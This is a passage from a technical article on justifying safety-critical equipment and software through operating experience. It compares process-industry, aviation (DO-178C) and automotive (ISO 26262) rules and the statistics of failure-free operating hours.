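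That judgement takes work, because a maintenance technician usually records what was wrong and not whether the fault would have prevented an emergency shutdown. For a Norwegian handbook of failure data, equipment experts and plant staff classified some thirty thousand maintenance notifications and work orders by hand, according to SINTEF's *New handbook reliability data for safety equipment*.

Some dangerous failures never appear in a maintenance record because nobody notices them. A thin pipe called an impulse line may connect the transmitter to the vessel. If it plugs while the vessel is at its usual 60 bar, the transmitter may keep reporting 60 bar. The reading looks normal, and only a real rise in pressure would reveal the problem.

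Plants use proof tests to look for failures such as a plugged line to the pressure transmitter. A technician raises the pressure at the sensor and checks that the system responds. Applying the pressure directly to the transmitter would show that the electronics work but would miss the plugged line. A full end-to-end test covers everything from the process fluid at the sensor to the process fluid at the valve.

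A failure that happens at a random time between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average. This gives the usual formula for a single device,

PFD = ½ × λ × T,

where PFD is the average probability of failure on demand, λ is the rate of dangerous failures that only a test will reveal, and T is the time between tests.

The twenty transmitters have run for 20 × 5 × 8,760 hours, or 876,000 hours. This example assumes that suitable tests have found no dangerous failures, including a test at the end of the period to detect any that occurred after the previous test. The 2003 edition accepts a failure rate from experience in the same environment at 70% confidence, for which the zero-failure rule gives 1.2/T instead of 3/T. The bound is then 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. With a test once a year, the PFD is 0.006, within the SIL 2 band. At 95% confidence it would be 0.015, which is only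 SIL 1. The PFDs of the valve and the logic solver also count toward the total that the SIL allows.

With four transmitters instead of twenty, the PFD would be 0.03 even at 70% confidence. A company with so few units can take its failure rate from a recognised industry source. NAMUR derived such a rate from eight years of fault reports on about 40,000 safety systems at some 40 companies. Netter gives the rate for a pressure-measuring channel as 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous failures per hour, which gives a PFD of 0.0044 with yearly tests. The company would still need its own evidence that the transmitter suits its process.

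If the manufacturer updated the transmitters' firmware after three years, all 876,000 hours may still be good evidence about how often the hardware fails, but only the last two years are direct evidence about the current software. exida's *What is prior use justification* points out that a manufacturer may have changed or replaced a device by the time a user has enough data. Endress+Hauser sells instruments with a fixed firmware version, partly so that customers can avoid repeating their trials.

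Many plants could not reconstruct a history like the one in this example. Bennerscheid and Kleinert wrote a program to find devices with 100,000 failure-free hours in the records of an oil cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The records omitted serial numbers, hardware and software versions, and important operating conditions such as pressure. The program could count the hours at each measuring point, but it could not show that they belonged to one version of one device, which the 2016 edition requires. In interviews at other process companies, some engineers did not know the procedure for showing prior use, and responsibility for it was often unclear.

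### Plant experience or a certificate?

The argument for certification is that an independent assessor has examined how the manufacturer designs, builds and tests the device. exida calls this a guarantee that the manufacturer has taken sufficient steps against systematic errors, and doubts that most users collect data consistently enough to make their own case. exida sells certification, and "guarantee" is too strong for a review of development methods. Its doubts about users' records are better founded, because they agree with Bennerscheid and Kleinert's findings and with a survey by Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) that found inadequate reporting of failures. Certification is also cheaper for each user, because the manufacturer can spread the cost over all the units it sells, as ProcessOnline's *Proven in prior use* notes.

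Supporters of plant experience reply that a certificate does not cover many of the problems that occur in use. *NE 130 has been revised* (NAMUR, 2023) argues in its abstract that neither a manufacturer nor a certificate can usually guarantee that a device suits widespread use in the process industry. It considers experience especially effective against systematic faults where the device meets the process, such as at a transmitter's impulse line. In Rockwell Automation's *Must Devices Be Certified for Use in Safety Instrumented Systems?*, the consultant Paul Gruhn adds that certificates may omit corrosion, vibration and plugged lines. Some certificates take their failure rates from tests that switch a solenoid valve 12 million times. Such tests suit machinery better than shutdown valves, which rarely move.

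According to a BIC Magazine article promoting the consultancy SIS-TECH, certified failure rates for field devices are between a third and a tenth of those in real plants, but the article does not present the data. One comparison of published figures gives a similar ratio. An analysis of one Emerson pressure transmitter gives 115 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours for the smart version, while NAMUR gives 1,000 for a pressure channel. But NAMUR's figure covers the whole measuring channel and many models, so the gap does not prove that Emerson's figure is wrong.

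The choice of failure data can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Netter describes a shutdown system with three level sensors and two valves. Two sources gave failure rates of 0.3 and 0.02 a year for the same sensor. With yearly tests, the higher rate put the system at SIL 1 and the lower rate put it at SIL 2. With monthly tests, the results were SIL 2 and SIL 3. Netter therefore dismisses calculations to four decimal places and warns that engineers who file a certificate and a calculation may stop asking whether the device fits the job.

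Plant users have a financial interest too. Netter estimates that NAMUR's pooled data saved the association's members at least 150 million euros by helping them avoid unjustified upgrades. Netter spent nearly thirty years at the chemical company Hoechst and its successor, and led NAMUR's work on an earlier safety recommendation.

The two kinds of evidence cover different faults, so it makes sense to use both where possible. A certificate is evidence about the design of the transmitter's software, including functions the plant has never used, while experience shows how the transmitter performs with the plant's fluid and maintenance. The 2010 version of NE 130 combined them by shortening the trial from a year to six months for devices developed to IEC 61508.

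## Aircraft software: service history in place of development evidence

Civil aviation relies more heavily on development evidence than the process industry does. The main software standard is DO-178C, which RTCA, a US standards body, published in 2011 to replace DO-178B of 1992. A safety analysis of the aircraft's systems first assigns each piece of software a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. Failure of level A software could be catastrophic, while failure of level E software would not affect safety. The level determines which objectives the developers must meet. DO-178B had 66 objectives for level A and fewer for lower levels. The level A objectives covered planning, development, verification, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority.

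A company seeking approval, called the applicant, can offer service history as an alternative way to meet some of these objectives. The standard does not specify how much history is enough. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) states that the applicant and the authority decide the amount case by case. The applicant has to set out the argument in a certification plan and get the authority to agree to it.

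Unlike a SIL, a DO-178 level has no failure rate attached to the software. The committee that wrote DO-178B looked for ways to estimate the probability of errors remaining after verification, but concluded that none gave trustworthy results. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the effect as a "virtual moratorium" on software reliability methods in aviation. This is a problem for service history arguments, because a long record with few failures is mostly evidence of a low failure rate. The committee avoided the problem by letting authorities judge service history qualitatively.

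### What counts as service history

In DO-178B, the term means an unbroken stretch of operation in a known environment, with somebody recording each failure as it happens. Because the stretch must be unbroken, an applicant cannot leave out the bad months. Whether the authority accepts the history depends on six matters:

- configuration management, meaning control over which version of the software ran where
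- how effective the problem reporting was
- how stable and mature the software is
- how relevant the earlier environment is to the new one
- the actual error rate during the period
- the effect of any modifications.

DO-178C adds the length of the history as a seventh item. It also gives the subject more space. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists separate subsections in DO-178C on relevance, sufficiency, the analysis of problems and the contents of the certification plan.

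DO-254, the corresponding standard for airborne electronic hardware, uses the term "service experience" and is more flexible. It lists four factors, and acceptance may depend on one or more of them. It also explicitly allows experience from outside aviation. However, applicants who claim service experience for hardware in level A and B functions must provide additional design assurance.

### The questions in the 2002 handbook

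Ferrell and Ferrell turned the provisions of DO-178B and the practice of other industries into worksheets with 88 questions. More than half concern problem reporting.

A supplier's count of failures can be too low because customers who find a way around a problem stop reporting it. The supplier may also log a recurring problem only once, or leave out problems found in its own laboratory. When only some customers install a patch, the service history is split between two versions. One worksheet question is whether the product alerts the user when something has gone wrong, since some software keeps running and produces wrong results with no sign of failure. The pattern of reports also matters, because a jump after each new release suggests that the supplier does not check its changes well.

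The questions about operation cover how earlier use of the software compares with its planned use on the aircraft, including training, procedures and operating modes. Ideally, the aircraft will need only functions that earlier users have exercised. Ferrell and Ferrell give the example of a product with 10,000 copies in use, of which only ten do a job similar to the proposed one, so only those ten contribute to the service history. The applicant also has to look again at problems that earlier users considered harmless, because those problems may be dangerous in the new role.

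The handbook's discussion of environment covers the computer that runs the software, including its memory, timing, communication channels and error recovery. Ferrell and Ferrell illustrate the risk of a changed environment with the Patriot, an American air-defence system designed to shoot down aircraft during fairly short attacks. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, its operators used it against missiles and left it running for days. Its clock error grew the longer it ran, and it failed to intercept an incoming Scud. The software had behaved as specified. Ferrell and Ferrell think this problem would have been hard to find in advance because the definition of the whole environment had changed.

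### How to compute the duration

The applicant needs to show that every required function has run many times and worked. Hours of use are only a substitute for this evidence, though longer use makes it more likely that each function has done so. The unit of measurement therefore has to suit the function. If some software runs only during landing, 10,000 eight-hour flights give 80,000 flight hours but only 10,000 uses. Aircraft maintenance has had the same problem. After an Aloha Airlines accident in 1988, US investigators found confusion between flight hours and flight cycles.

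In the simplest calculation, service history runs from the software's entry into service until the applicant submits the certification plan. The handbook also shows a method that restarts the count after a safety-related problem. Software that has been in service for five years, with a safety correction after the third, would have five years of history by the first method and two by the second. DO-178B does not specify which to use. Ferrell and Ferrell also leave the choice open, noting that some reliability models restart the count after a major change while others adjust for it.

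Whichever method they choose, applicants have to exclude time from dissimilar uses. They then divide the number of errors by the remaining hours, landings or other units to get an error rate. DO-178B does not say whether a dangerous error should count for more than a trivial one.

The worksheets call for an acceptable error rate, and a method of calculating it, to be set before anyone analyses the data. This is sensible, because an applicant who had already seen the results could choose a limit to fit them. But the handbook's timeline allows the parties to renegotiate the rate afterwards, which weakens the protection.

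When hours are added up across several copies, at least one copy should run long enough to support a claim of stability, according to DO-248C, a companion to DO-178C cited by Mutuel and colleagues. A thousand copies that restart every day can build up many hours without revealing a fault that appears only after months of continuous power, such as an overflowing counter on the Boeing 787.

### Objectives that service history cannot meet

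Ferrell and Ferrell find that even an excellent service record is relevant to only two of the six areas of objectives, configuration management and verification. Verification accounts for about 60% of the objectives, and years of use resemble several kinds of testing, including random and stress testing. But use is a poor test of error handling, because that code rarely runs. A service record also provides no direct evidence about how the developers planned the software, wrote it or controlled its quality.

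RTCA committee SC-190 and a group of certification authorities each tried to draw up tables showing which objectives service history could fully or partly satisfy. The wider aviation community did not accept either attempt. In practice, an applicant needs to combine the history with whatever development records survive, or with further testing.

Engineers can also limit the harm the software can do. They can put it inside a "wrapper", a second program that checks its inputs and blocks functions the aircraft doesn't need. A separate monitor can check for implausible outputs. But these additions make the system more complicated, and Ferrell and Ferrell warn that service history may be the wrong approach for highly critical systems.

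### The search for a minimum duration

SC-190 also discussed how long a service history should be. A subgroup on ground systems for communication, navigation and air traffic management considered minimum durations that would increase with the criticality of the software, but its members could not agree on any. The proposals came from the field of software reliability, which some people did not consider mature enough to support them.

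Later European documents did give figures. ED-153, a 2009 guideline for air navigation software, requires at least 8,760 hours (one year) without a failure at its second-strictest level and 4,380 hours at the level below. It does not allow the service-history argument at the strictest level. The figures come from engineering judgement, and the guideline forbids applicants to use a reliability model to show that their history is long enough. By the zero-failure rule, 8,760 hours show only that the failure rate is below 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or about three failures a year, at 95% confidence. A year of use can show that a system has become stable, but it gives very little evidence about rare failures.

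The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published service-history thresholds for hardware in 2012. A component for a level A function needed at least two years of use and more than a million hours in aircraft or other safety applications. Alternatively, 100,000 such hours were enough if the component also had more than ten million hours in other uses, such as banking or telecommunications. For level C, 100,000 hours of any kind were enough. Even a million failure-free hours are far too few to show that a component meets the target for catastrophic failures, which is less than one in a billion flight hours. As with the railway figure in EN 50129, most of the assurance has to come from other evidence.

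### The item-by-item method in the Thales study

Mutuel, Bayle and Aime carried out their study at the avionics company Thales, with FAA funding. They first expanded the existing guidance into a series of decision diagrams. The applicant begins by considering how critical the product is and how its failures affect users, then how novel and complex it is. The applicant next compares the old and new installations, including the product's exact version, connections, settings and the data it exchanges, and finally fits a reliability model to the failure data. A negative answer at any stage casts doubt on whether the service history can be used.

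The comparison is strict. In one example, a unit has two redundant inputs for the same signal, and the earlier aircraft used one while the new aircraft will use the other. The second input may activate different software functions even though the two look interchangeable, so the applicant must analyse the design or test both arrangements.

The failure rate of each function needs similar care. A function that runs only after something has failed will probably show fewer faults per flight hour than a low-level function that runs in every cycle of the program, because it hardly ever runs. Mutuel and colleagues recommend dividing the number of faults in each function by the time that function spent running.

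Most operators do not collect data this detailed. An airline wants its aircraft back in service quickly, and its report may omit the flight hours. A repair centre under the same pressure may replace a whole set of components without finding out which one failed, and throw them all away.

Most paths through the diagrams end with the applicant discarding the service history. The study finds it usable only in restricted cases at level D. It also reports that certification projects were considering service experience only for level D hardware and not for software at all, so the study had no real software histories to analyse. It attributes this to a lack of agreement about how well a reliability model must fit the data before anyone can rely on its predictions. This is the view of researchers at one company, but it is consistent with Ferrell and Ferrell's remark fourteen years earlier that use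 of the method had been limited. It also fits the FAA's instructions to its own staff, the *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), which have chapters on previously developed software, legacy systems and reuse, but none on service history.

### The system-level method

Mutuel and colleagues' second method avoids most of this detail by treating the product as a black box. The applicant describes the product's inputs, outputs and behaviour, with more detail for higher DO-178C levels and some of the work done independently. If the description is good enough and the product has been in service long enough, the applicant can claim the equivalent of one of these levels.

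The minimum service period comes from the tolerable probability of the failure condition, meaning the effect on the aircraft that the designers want to prevent. Let P be that probability per flight hour, and let C be the contribution of the reused part to the failure condition. The part's own failure rate must then be below P/C, and the minimum period is the inverse of that rate:

T = C/P.

The study does not define C precisely. Dividing P by C makes sense if C is the chance that a failure of the part leads to the failure condition despite other safeguards. If C is instead the part's share of the tolerable risk, the formula should multiply P by C, and the required period would be much longer.

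The table compares the recommended minimums with the periods that would apply if every failure of the part caused the failure condition. It uses the upper edge of each probability band.

| Level | Effect of failure | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Flight hours if C = 1 | Minimum flight hours proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 1 million |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 10,000 |
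| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 100 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 1 |

The proposed figures are a thousandth of those in the previous column, so they imply that C is 1/1,000 at every level. Mutuel and colleagues say they derived the figures from statistics for large transport aircraft. For a particular product, someone would have to show that 999 in 1,000 failures of the part would not lead to the failure condition. Service history alone is unlikely to show that, since the part may have failed only once or never. Mutuel and colleagues admit that C may be difficult to justify and that an applicant is unlikely to have a value for it.

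The five hundred factory controllers have 17.5 million hours of operation, more than seventeen times the minimum for level A, but they would still need the black-box description and evidence that factory use resembles flight. Under Annex D of IEC 61508, the same record qualifies them only for SIL 1.

The study makes another large assumption. The tolerable probabilities were originally meant for random failures, but Mutuel and colleagues, lacking better statistics, assume that design faults cause failures just as often. DO-178B explicitly says that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so their method would introduce a connection that the standard rejects.

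### Testing the one-failure criterion

The study's test for sufficient service is "no more than one failure" in the period T, where one failure in T hours is the permitted rate. A product can easily pass this test even if its true failure rate is higher than permitted.

Consider a product whose failure rate is exactly the permitted maximum. It has one failure in T hours on average. From the formula for a clean record, the chance that it has none is

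exp(−1) = 0.368.

A clean record over this period therefore gives only 1 − 0.368, or about 63%, confidence that the true rate is below the maximum. The chance of exactly one failure is also 0.368, so the chance of one or none is 0.736, and a record with one failure gives only about 26% confidence.

A product that fails at twice the permitted rate would still pass 41% of the time, compared with 20% at three times the permitted rate and 4% at five times. The criterion would reject most very bad products, but it could not reliably distinguish an acceptable product from one that fails two or three times as often as permitted.

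Reaching 95% confidence would take three times as long with no failures, and 4.74 times as long with one. At level A, that means 3 million or 4.74 million flight hours instead of 1 million. DO-248C gives 95% as an example of the confidence an authority might require. The study quotes this in an appendix, but its own criterion provides much less than 95% confidence, even with no failures.

The study is also inconsistent about level A. The criterion allows one failure, but the study's definition of the equivalent level requires a product that performs its function "without any fault or failure". Even if no failures are allowed, the confidence is only 63%.

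The confidence level is a smaller problem than the value of C. Correcting the confidence level would multiply the required hours by three to five, but assuming that C is 1/1,000 divides them by a thousand. If C were 1/100, level A would need ten million hours before any allowance for confidence.

Mutuel and colleagues present the system-level method as free of the limitations of the item-by-item method. It does need less information about the product's internal design, and a stated number of hours would make negotiations with the authority more predictable. But it still depends on an accurate count of failures. If the limit is one failure, one more that an airline did not report could turn a rejection into an acceptance.

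### Guidance since 2016

The FAA lists the study among its research reports, but a notice at the front says the study is not FAA policy. The study acknowledges that authorities would have to change their guidelines before anyone could use the system-level method.

Eight months later, the FAA kept to the existing approach. Its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one. A developer who uses DO-178C should satisfy all the objectives for the software's level.

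Under the circular, a company that wants to reuse software the FAA approved under an earlier version of the standard must check the software's usage history for safety-related difficulties, airworthiness directives (the FAA's mandatory orders to correct unsafe conditions) and unresolved problem reports that could affect safety in the new installation. If it finds any, it must plan how to resolve them. If the history is acceptable, the original software level is high enough, and the software needs no changes, the original approval can support the new installation. That approval was based on development evidence, so the usage history is a further check and does not replace that evidence.

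EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* also allows an applicant to use another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for the particular product. An applicant with a good service history can still make a case to either agency, but has to negotiate how many hours are enough.

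## Road vehicles: the proven-in-use argument in ISO 26262

Carmakers build far more copies of a product than aircraft manufacturers do, and they have to finish validation before mass production starts. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012) explains that IEC 61508 assumes single or low-volume systems, which engineers install and then validate at a plant. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to carmaking. Clause 14 of ISO 26262 Part 8 sets out the proven-in-use argument, including how many hours of operation a carmaker needs.

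The number of hours required depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. Engineers identify each hazard, set a safety goal to prevent it, and assign an ASIL according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. For an airbag, one hazard is unwanted inflation, and the safety goal is that the bag inflates only in a crash that requires it.

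### Candidates and changes

The standard uses the term "candidate" for whatever a carmaker wants proven-in-use credit for. According to Schlummer (2012), *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise*, a doctoral thesis that analyses the draft of the first edition, a candidate can be a whole system, a function, a piece of hardware or software, or even a document such as a test specification. It may come from an earlier car, another safety-related industry or a mass-market product not designed for cars.

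The draft also listed parts developed before the standard existed, although its scope excluded systems already in production. Some experts concluded that the argument could never apply. Schlummer disagreed, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018) supports Schlummer's view. The current edition exempts old systems, but covers alterations to them and their integration with new ones. A carmaker can therefore keep an old, unaltered airbag controller in an old model without an argument, but needs one to put that controller in a new model.

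A proven-in-use argument starts with a specification of the candidate, its safety goals and their ASILs, and the situations in which it will operate. If nobody has assigned an ASIL, the carmaker must assume ASIL D. Engineers then look for differences between the old use and the new one, such as software corrections, new development tools, a different position in the car, and updates to other components that exchange data with the candidate.

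Changes to settings also count if they could affect a safety goal. Suppose the carmaker raises the airbag's crash threshold for a heavier model. The code is the same, but the controller will respond differently to the same impact, so operating hours at the old threshold are no longer direct evidence about when the bag inflates. The carmaker can disregard a change only after showing that it does not affect safety.

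### What counts as an incident

The carmaker next counts observable incidents, which are events that it can observe, that the candidate caused, and that had the potential to violate a safety goal. An event can count even if nobody was hurt and the candidate did not fail completely.

This definition covers more than accidents, which is sensible because most dangerous faults do not lead to one. But Schlummer points out that almost any fault has some potential to violate a safety goal, and the standard does not specify how much potential is enough for a fault to count. If an airbag's warning light comes on for a few seconds and then goes out, engineers could reasonably disagree about whether to count it.

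The carmaker calculates a separate incident rate for each safety goal, always per hour of operation. According to Analog Devices, ISO 26262 has no low-demand category like the one in IEC 61508. An hourly rate suits unwanted airbag inflation, which could happen at any moment of driving, but is much less suitable for an airbag's failure to inflate when needed. Most airbags never have to inflate, so hours without an incident are evidence only where the car's diagnostics would have reported a fault in advance.

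Wiedenhofer's *Field Monitoring and the Continuous Pursuit of Functional Safety* describes monitoring cars for incidents after they are sold as a continuing duty under ISO 26262. The manufacturer has to consider what customer returns and failures on the road mean for safety. The same process supplies the data for a later proven-in-use argument.

### The target rates

Schlummer gives the following rates and minimum hours from the draft of the first edition. Analog Devices' calculation for the 2018 edition gives the same 12 million hours for a rate of 10⁻⁷. The 95% column, added for comparison, is not in the standard.

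| ASIL | Incident rate per hour must be below | Hours with no incident, 70% confidence | Hours with no incident, 95% confidence | Interim limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | 3 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 300 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| B | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 300 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 30 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

ISO 26262 uses the same chi-squared formula as the earlier examples, but at 70% confidence, so a clean record has to last 1.2 divided by the target rate instead of 3 divided by it. Showing a rate below one in ten million hours therefore takes 12 million hours under ISO 26262 and 30 million under IEC 61508. The five hundred factory controllers have 17.5 million hours, which is enough for ASIL A but not for ASIL B.

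A carmaker can still make a successful proven-in-use argument after an incident, but it needs more hours of operation. At ASIL D, one incident raises the requirement from 1.2 billion hours to 2.44 billion. At ASIL B, ten incidents raise it from 120 million hours to 1.25 billion.

The interim limits apply when a carmaker wants credit soon after production starts, before any incident has occurred. They are three times looser, so at 70% confidence an ASIL D candidate would need about 400 million hours. Schlummer found no explanation in the standard for the factor of three, or for giving ASIL B and ASIL C the same rate.

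### How long a fleet takes

Suppose a carmaker has sold 100,000 cars with the same airbag controller. Carmakers commonly assume that a car is driven 400 hours a year when they have no better figure, so the fleet accumulates 40 million hours a year. It reaches the minimum hours for ASIL A in less than four months, although the standard also requires observing each unit for at least a year. Reaching the minimum takes three years for ASIL B or C and 30 years for ASIL D, which would take 75 years at 95% confidence.

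Even 30 years is optimistic, because the carmaker may lose track of the cars. If it receives repair data only during a two-year warranty, it can count only 800 hours per car. The 100,000 cars then provide at most 80 million hours, too few even for ASIL B. An ASIL D claim would need 1.5 million cars with no incidents.

Schlummer works through a similar case for an ASIL D system with one incident, in a model selling 30,000 cars a month. The thesis gives 76 months as the time needed to collect 2.44 billion hours, but its stated assumptions lead to about 114 months, or nine and a half years. With a two-year warranty, the carmaker collects 288 million hours in the first two years of production. After that, the 720,000 cars under warranty at any time add 24 million hours a month. Schlummer calls the sales figure utopian for a single model and concludes that low-volume models cannot realistically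 meet the targets.

The rule is much easier to meet for parts that many models share, because the carmaker may add up the hours from all of them. Ten million cars with the same part accumulate 4 billion hours a year, more than three times the ASIL D minimum. But the hours can be combined only if the cars use the same version of the part under sufficiently similar conditions, and a control unit's software or settings often differ between models.

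The choice of which hours to count also matters. Kimmerle, Dvorsky and Liess (2025), in *Failure Rates from Data of Field Returns*, calculate failure rates for cables, fuses and other electrical parts per hour of lifetime, because parts age even when a car is parked. By that measure, 100,000 cars produce 876 million hours a year and would pass 1.2 billion in less than a year and a half. This is a reasonable way to study corrosion in a cable joint, but it would be very misleading for software that runs only while somebody is driving.

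### Is 70% confidence enough?

At a 70% confidence level, a candidate whose true incident rate is exactly at the limit has a 30% chance of passing with no recorded incidents, compared with 5% at a 95% level. If the true rate is twice the limit, the chances are 9% and about 0.25%. Schlummer notes that 90%, 95% and 99% are the usual levels in practice, and that 70% makes the required operating time much shorter.

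The target rates partly make up for this. In the draft that Schlummer analysed, the limit on dangerous random hardware failures for ASIL D was 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the proven-in-use limit. A clean record of 1.2 billion hours gives a 95% upper bound of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a quarter of that hardware limit. Schlummer treats ASIL D as roughly equivalent to SIL 3, for which Annex D of IEC 61508 requires 300 million hours at 95% confidence. The automotive standard therefore requires four times as many hours for a comparable function, despite its lower confidence level.

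Analog Devices explains that IEC 61508 uses these hours as evidence against systematic failures, while ISO 26262 uses them to show a low combined rate of random and systematic failures. The proven-in-use limit therefore has to cover more than the hardware limit does.

Schlummer considers the rates almost disproportionately strict. The thesis compares them with aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures, and with an estimated 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ core meltdowns a year at a German nuclear reactor. These comparisons leave out the number of cars. If ten million cars have a part with an incident rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and each runs for 400 hours a year, they will have about four incidents a year in total. Most would probably harm nobody, but a limit ten or a hundred times looser would be hard to defend for a fault in the steering or brakes.

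There are other reasons to accept 70%. The carmaker has to analyse changes as well as count hours, and field monitoring can reveal a mistake after approval. Carmakers also have large warranty databases that link each car's records by its vehicle identification number, while a plant with twenty pressure transmitters has nothing comparable.

The calculation assumes that the carmaker learns of every incident. Analog Devices notes that software glitches often disappear quickly and are hard to reproduce, and that people are used to tolerating them. A driver whose dashboard goes blank for two seconds may never report it. If the carmaker hears of only 40% of incidents, a clean record supports a bound two and a half times the calculated one. That is as large as the difference between 70% and 95% confidence, and the reporting rate can't be looked up in a statistical table. Kimmerle and colleagues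 include estimates of untracked parts and unreported failures in their method, which they call "dark figures", but the automotive formula has no term for them.

### The trouble with warranty data

Carmakers built their warranty databases mainly to settle payments with repair shops. A repair record may distinguish only between an electrical fault, a short circuit, a broken connection and a defective component, which is not enough to identify a particular sensor failure. The carmaker may then need the fault codes that a workshop reads from the car's control units. But a mechanic who connects the diagnostic device several times can record the same fault repeatedly, and the repair itself can trigger new codes.

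Some entries are wrong. Schlummer describes repair dates earlier than the car's production date, and mileages a thousand times too high because a workshop misread a decimal point. The thesis quotes one estimate that up to 20% of entries can be unusable. The result looks better than it should if analysts discard a record of a real incident, or if they count cars that have been produced but not yet sold.

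Data from a two-year warranty period also provide little evidence about a ten-year-old car. The formula assumes a constant incident rate, but complex electronics can fail more often when new, and parts can wear out later. The standard requires additional measures when the rate is not constant, but Schlummer found no details of these measures. The thesis proposes estimating how incidents develop over time from the field data, including how far different cars are driven, and tests this on a real vehicle system. This method would use the data better than a single average rate does, but it would still have to extrapolate to ages for which the carmaker has no records, although some manufacturers keep data after the warranty ends.

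### Use in practice and the next edition

It is unclear how often carmakers use the argument. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) says that the standard lets developers bypass its development process only in exceptional cases, and that proven in use is a common way to do so. Given the hours in the table, the argument seems most practical for ASIL A, or for parts in millions of cars.

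ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), by the training company Omnex, lists the second draft for the fourth quarter of 2026 and publication for the second quarter of 2028. Ward (2025), in *Evolution of Functional Safety*, had expected publication in late 2027.

Ward, of the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, also says the new edition has to deal with a change in car design. The original standard assumed separate systems for jobs such as braking and steering, but newer cars run many functions on a few central computers. Ward thinks the standard's existing methods for qualifying reused software components were designed for older uses. ISO has meanwhile drafted a separate specification for existing software, PAS 8926. Developers who follow it classify the software, analyse the impact of reusing it and, for one class, evaluate whether it is suitable.

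Central computers also make proven-in-use arguments harder. A braking program may have run for 120 million hours without incident on its own control unit, but on a shared computer it competes with other programs for memory and processor time. The carmaker would have to show that this makes no difference before counting any of those hours.

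## Why failure-free running cannot show one failure in a billion hours

The strictest automotive target, fewer than one incident in a billion hours, is also the aviation target for a catastrophic failure. But aircraft fleets accumulate hours far more slowly than cars do, and the certification authority must decide whether a design is safe before it carries any passengers.

The aviation figure comes from accident statistics and an assumption. According to *AMJ25.1309*, an older European advisory document, problems with aircraft systems caused about a tenth of serious accidents, and in new designs such accidents should happen no more than once in ten million flight hours. Engineers can't check whether a design meets that limit until they have analysed all its systems together. The document therefore assumes, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent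 it from flying on safely. Dividing the limit equally among them allows each a rate of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Littlewood and Strigini did not find a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour unreasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about one chance in ten of suffering a particular catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one. But their example also shows how hard the target is to confirm. The one-in-ten chance implies that the fleet flies about 100 million hours in total. If it flew them all without a failure, the aircraft would be due for retirement, and the zero-failure rule would still give a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, thirty times the target.

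### Converting the target into test time

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such a system on the ground. Both worked at NASA. They assumed a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The mean time to failure is then

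10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

With n copies on test, the first failure comes after an average of 10¹⁰/n hours. The first column of results below is Butler and Finelli's, and the other two use the hourly target.

| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure, 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight | Average wait for one failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour | Failure-free time for 95% confidence, 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
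| 1 | 1.14 million years | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 11,400 years | 34,200 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 1,140 years | 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 11 years | 34 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that testers would rarely be able to afford more than ten copies. They also showed that waiting for a single failure is not enough. Suppose the testers accept a 5% chance of rejecting a system that just meets the target. If they stop at the first failure, a system ten times worse than the target will pass about 60% of the time. To reduce that chance to about 1%, they must wait for three failures, which takes 342 years on average even with 10,000 copies.

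Testers can save time by running the inputs faster than they would arrive in service, but this works only for systems that receive inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that gets one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing, and a system that gets one a month needs 16 days. A flight-control computer gets ten or more inputs every second, so there is no idle time to skip. Somebody also has to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

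Small programs that act on demand are a much easier case. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reported running 320 tests per second on each processor core, with checking the answers taking most of the time. At that speed, one core completes about 27 million tests a day. For software that runs continuously, Ashmore thought it barely plausible to complete even the 4.61 million hours needed to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

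### An even chance of doing as well again

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by asking what an observer should believe after watching a system run for t hours without a failure. They began with an observer who treats every failure rate r as equally likely. At rate r, the chance of a clean record is exp(−rt). By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief about r after seeing the record is proportional to this, and scaling it so that the total probability is one gives the density

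t exp(−rt).

If the rate is r, the chance of surviving another s hours is exp(−rs). Averaging over all the rates the system might have gives

∫₀^∞ t exp(−rt) exp(−rs) dr = t/(t + s).

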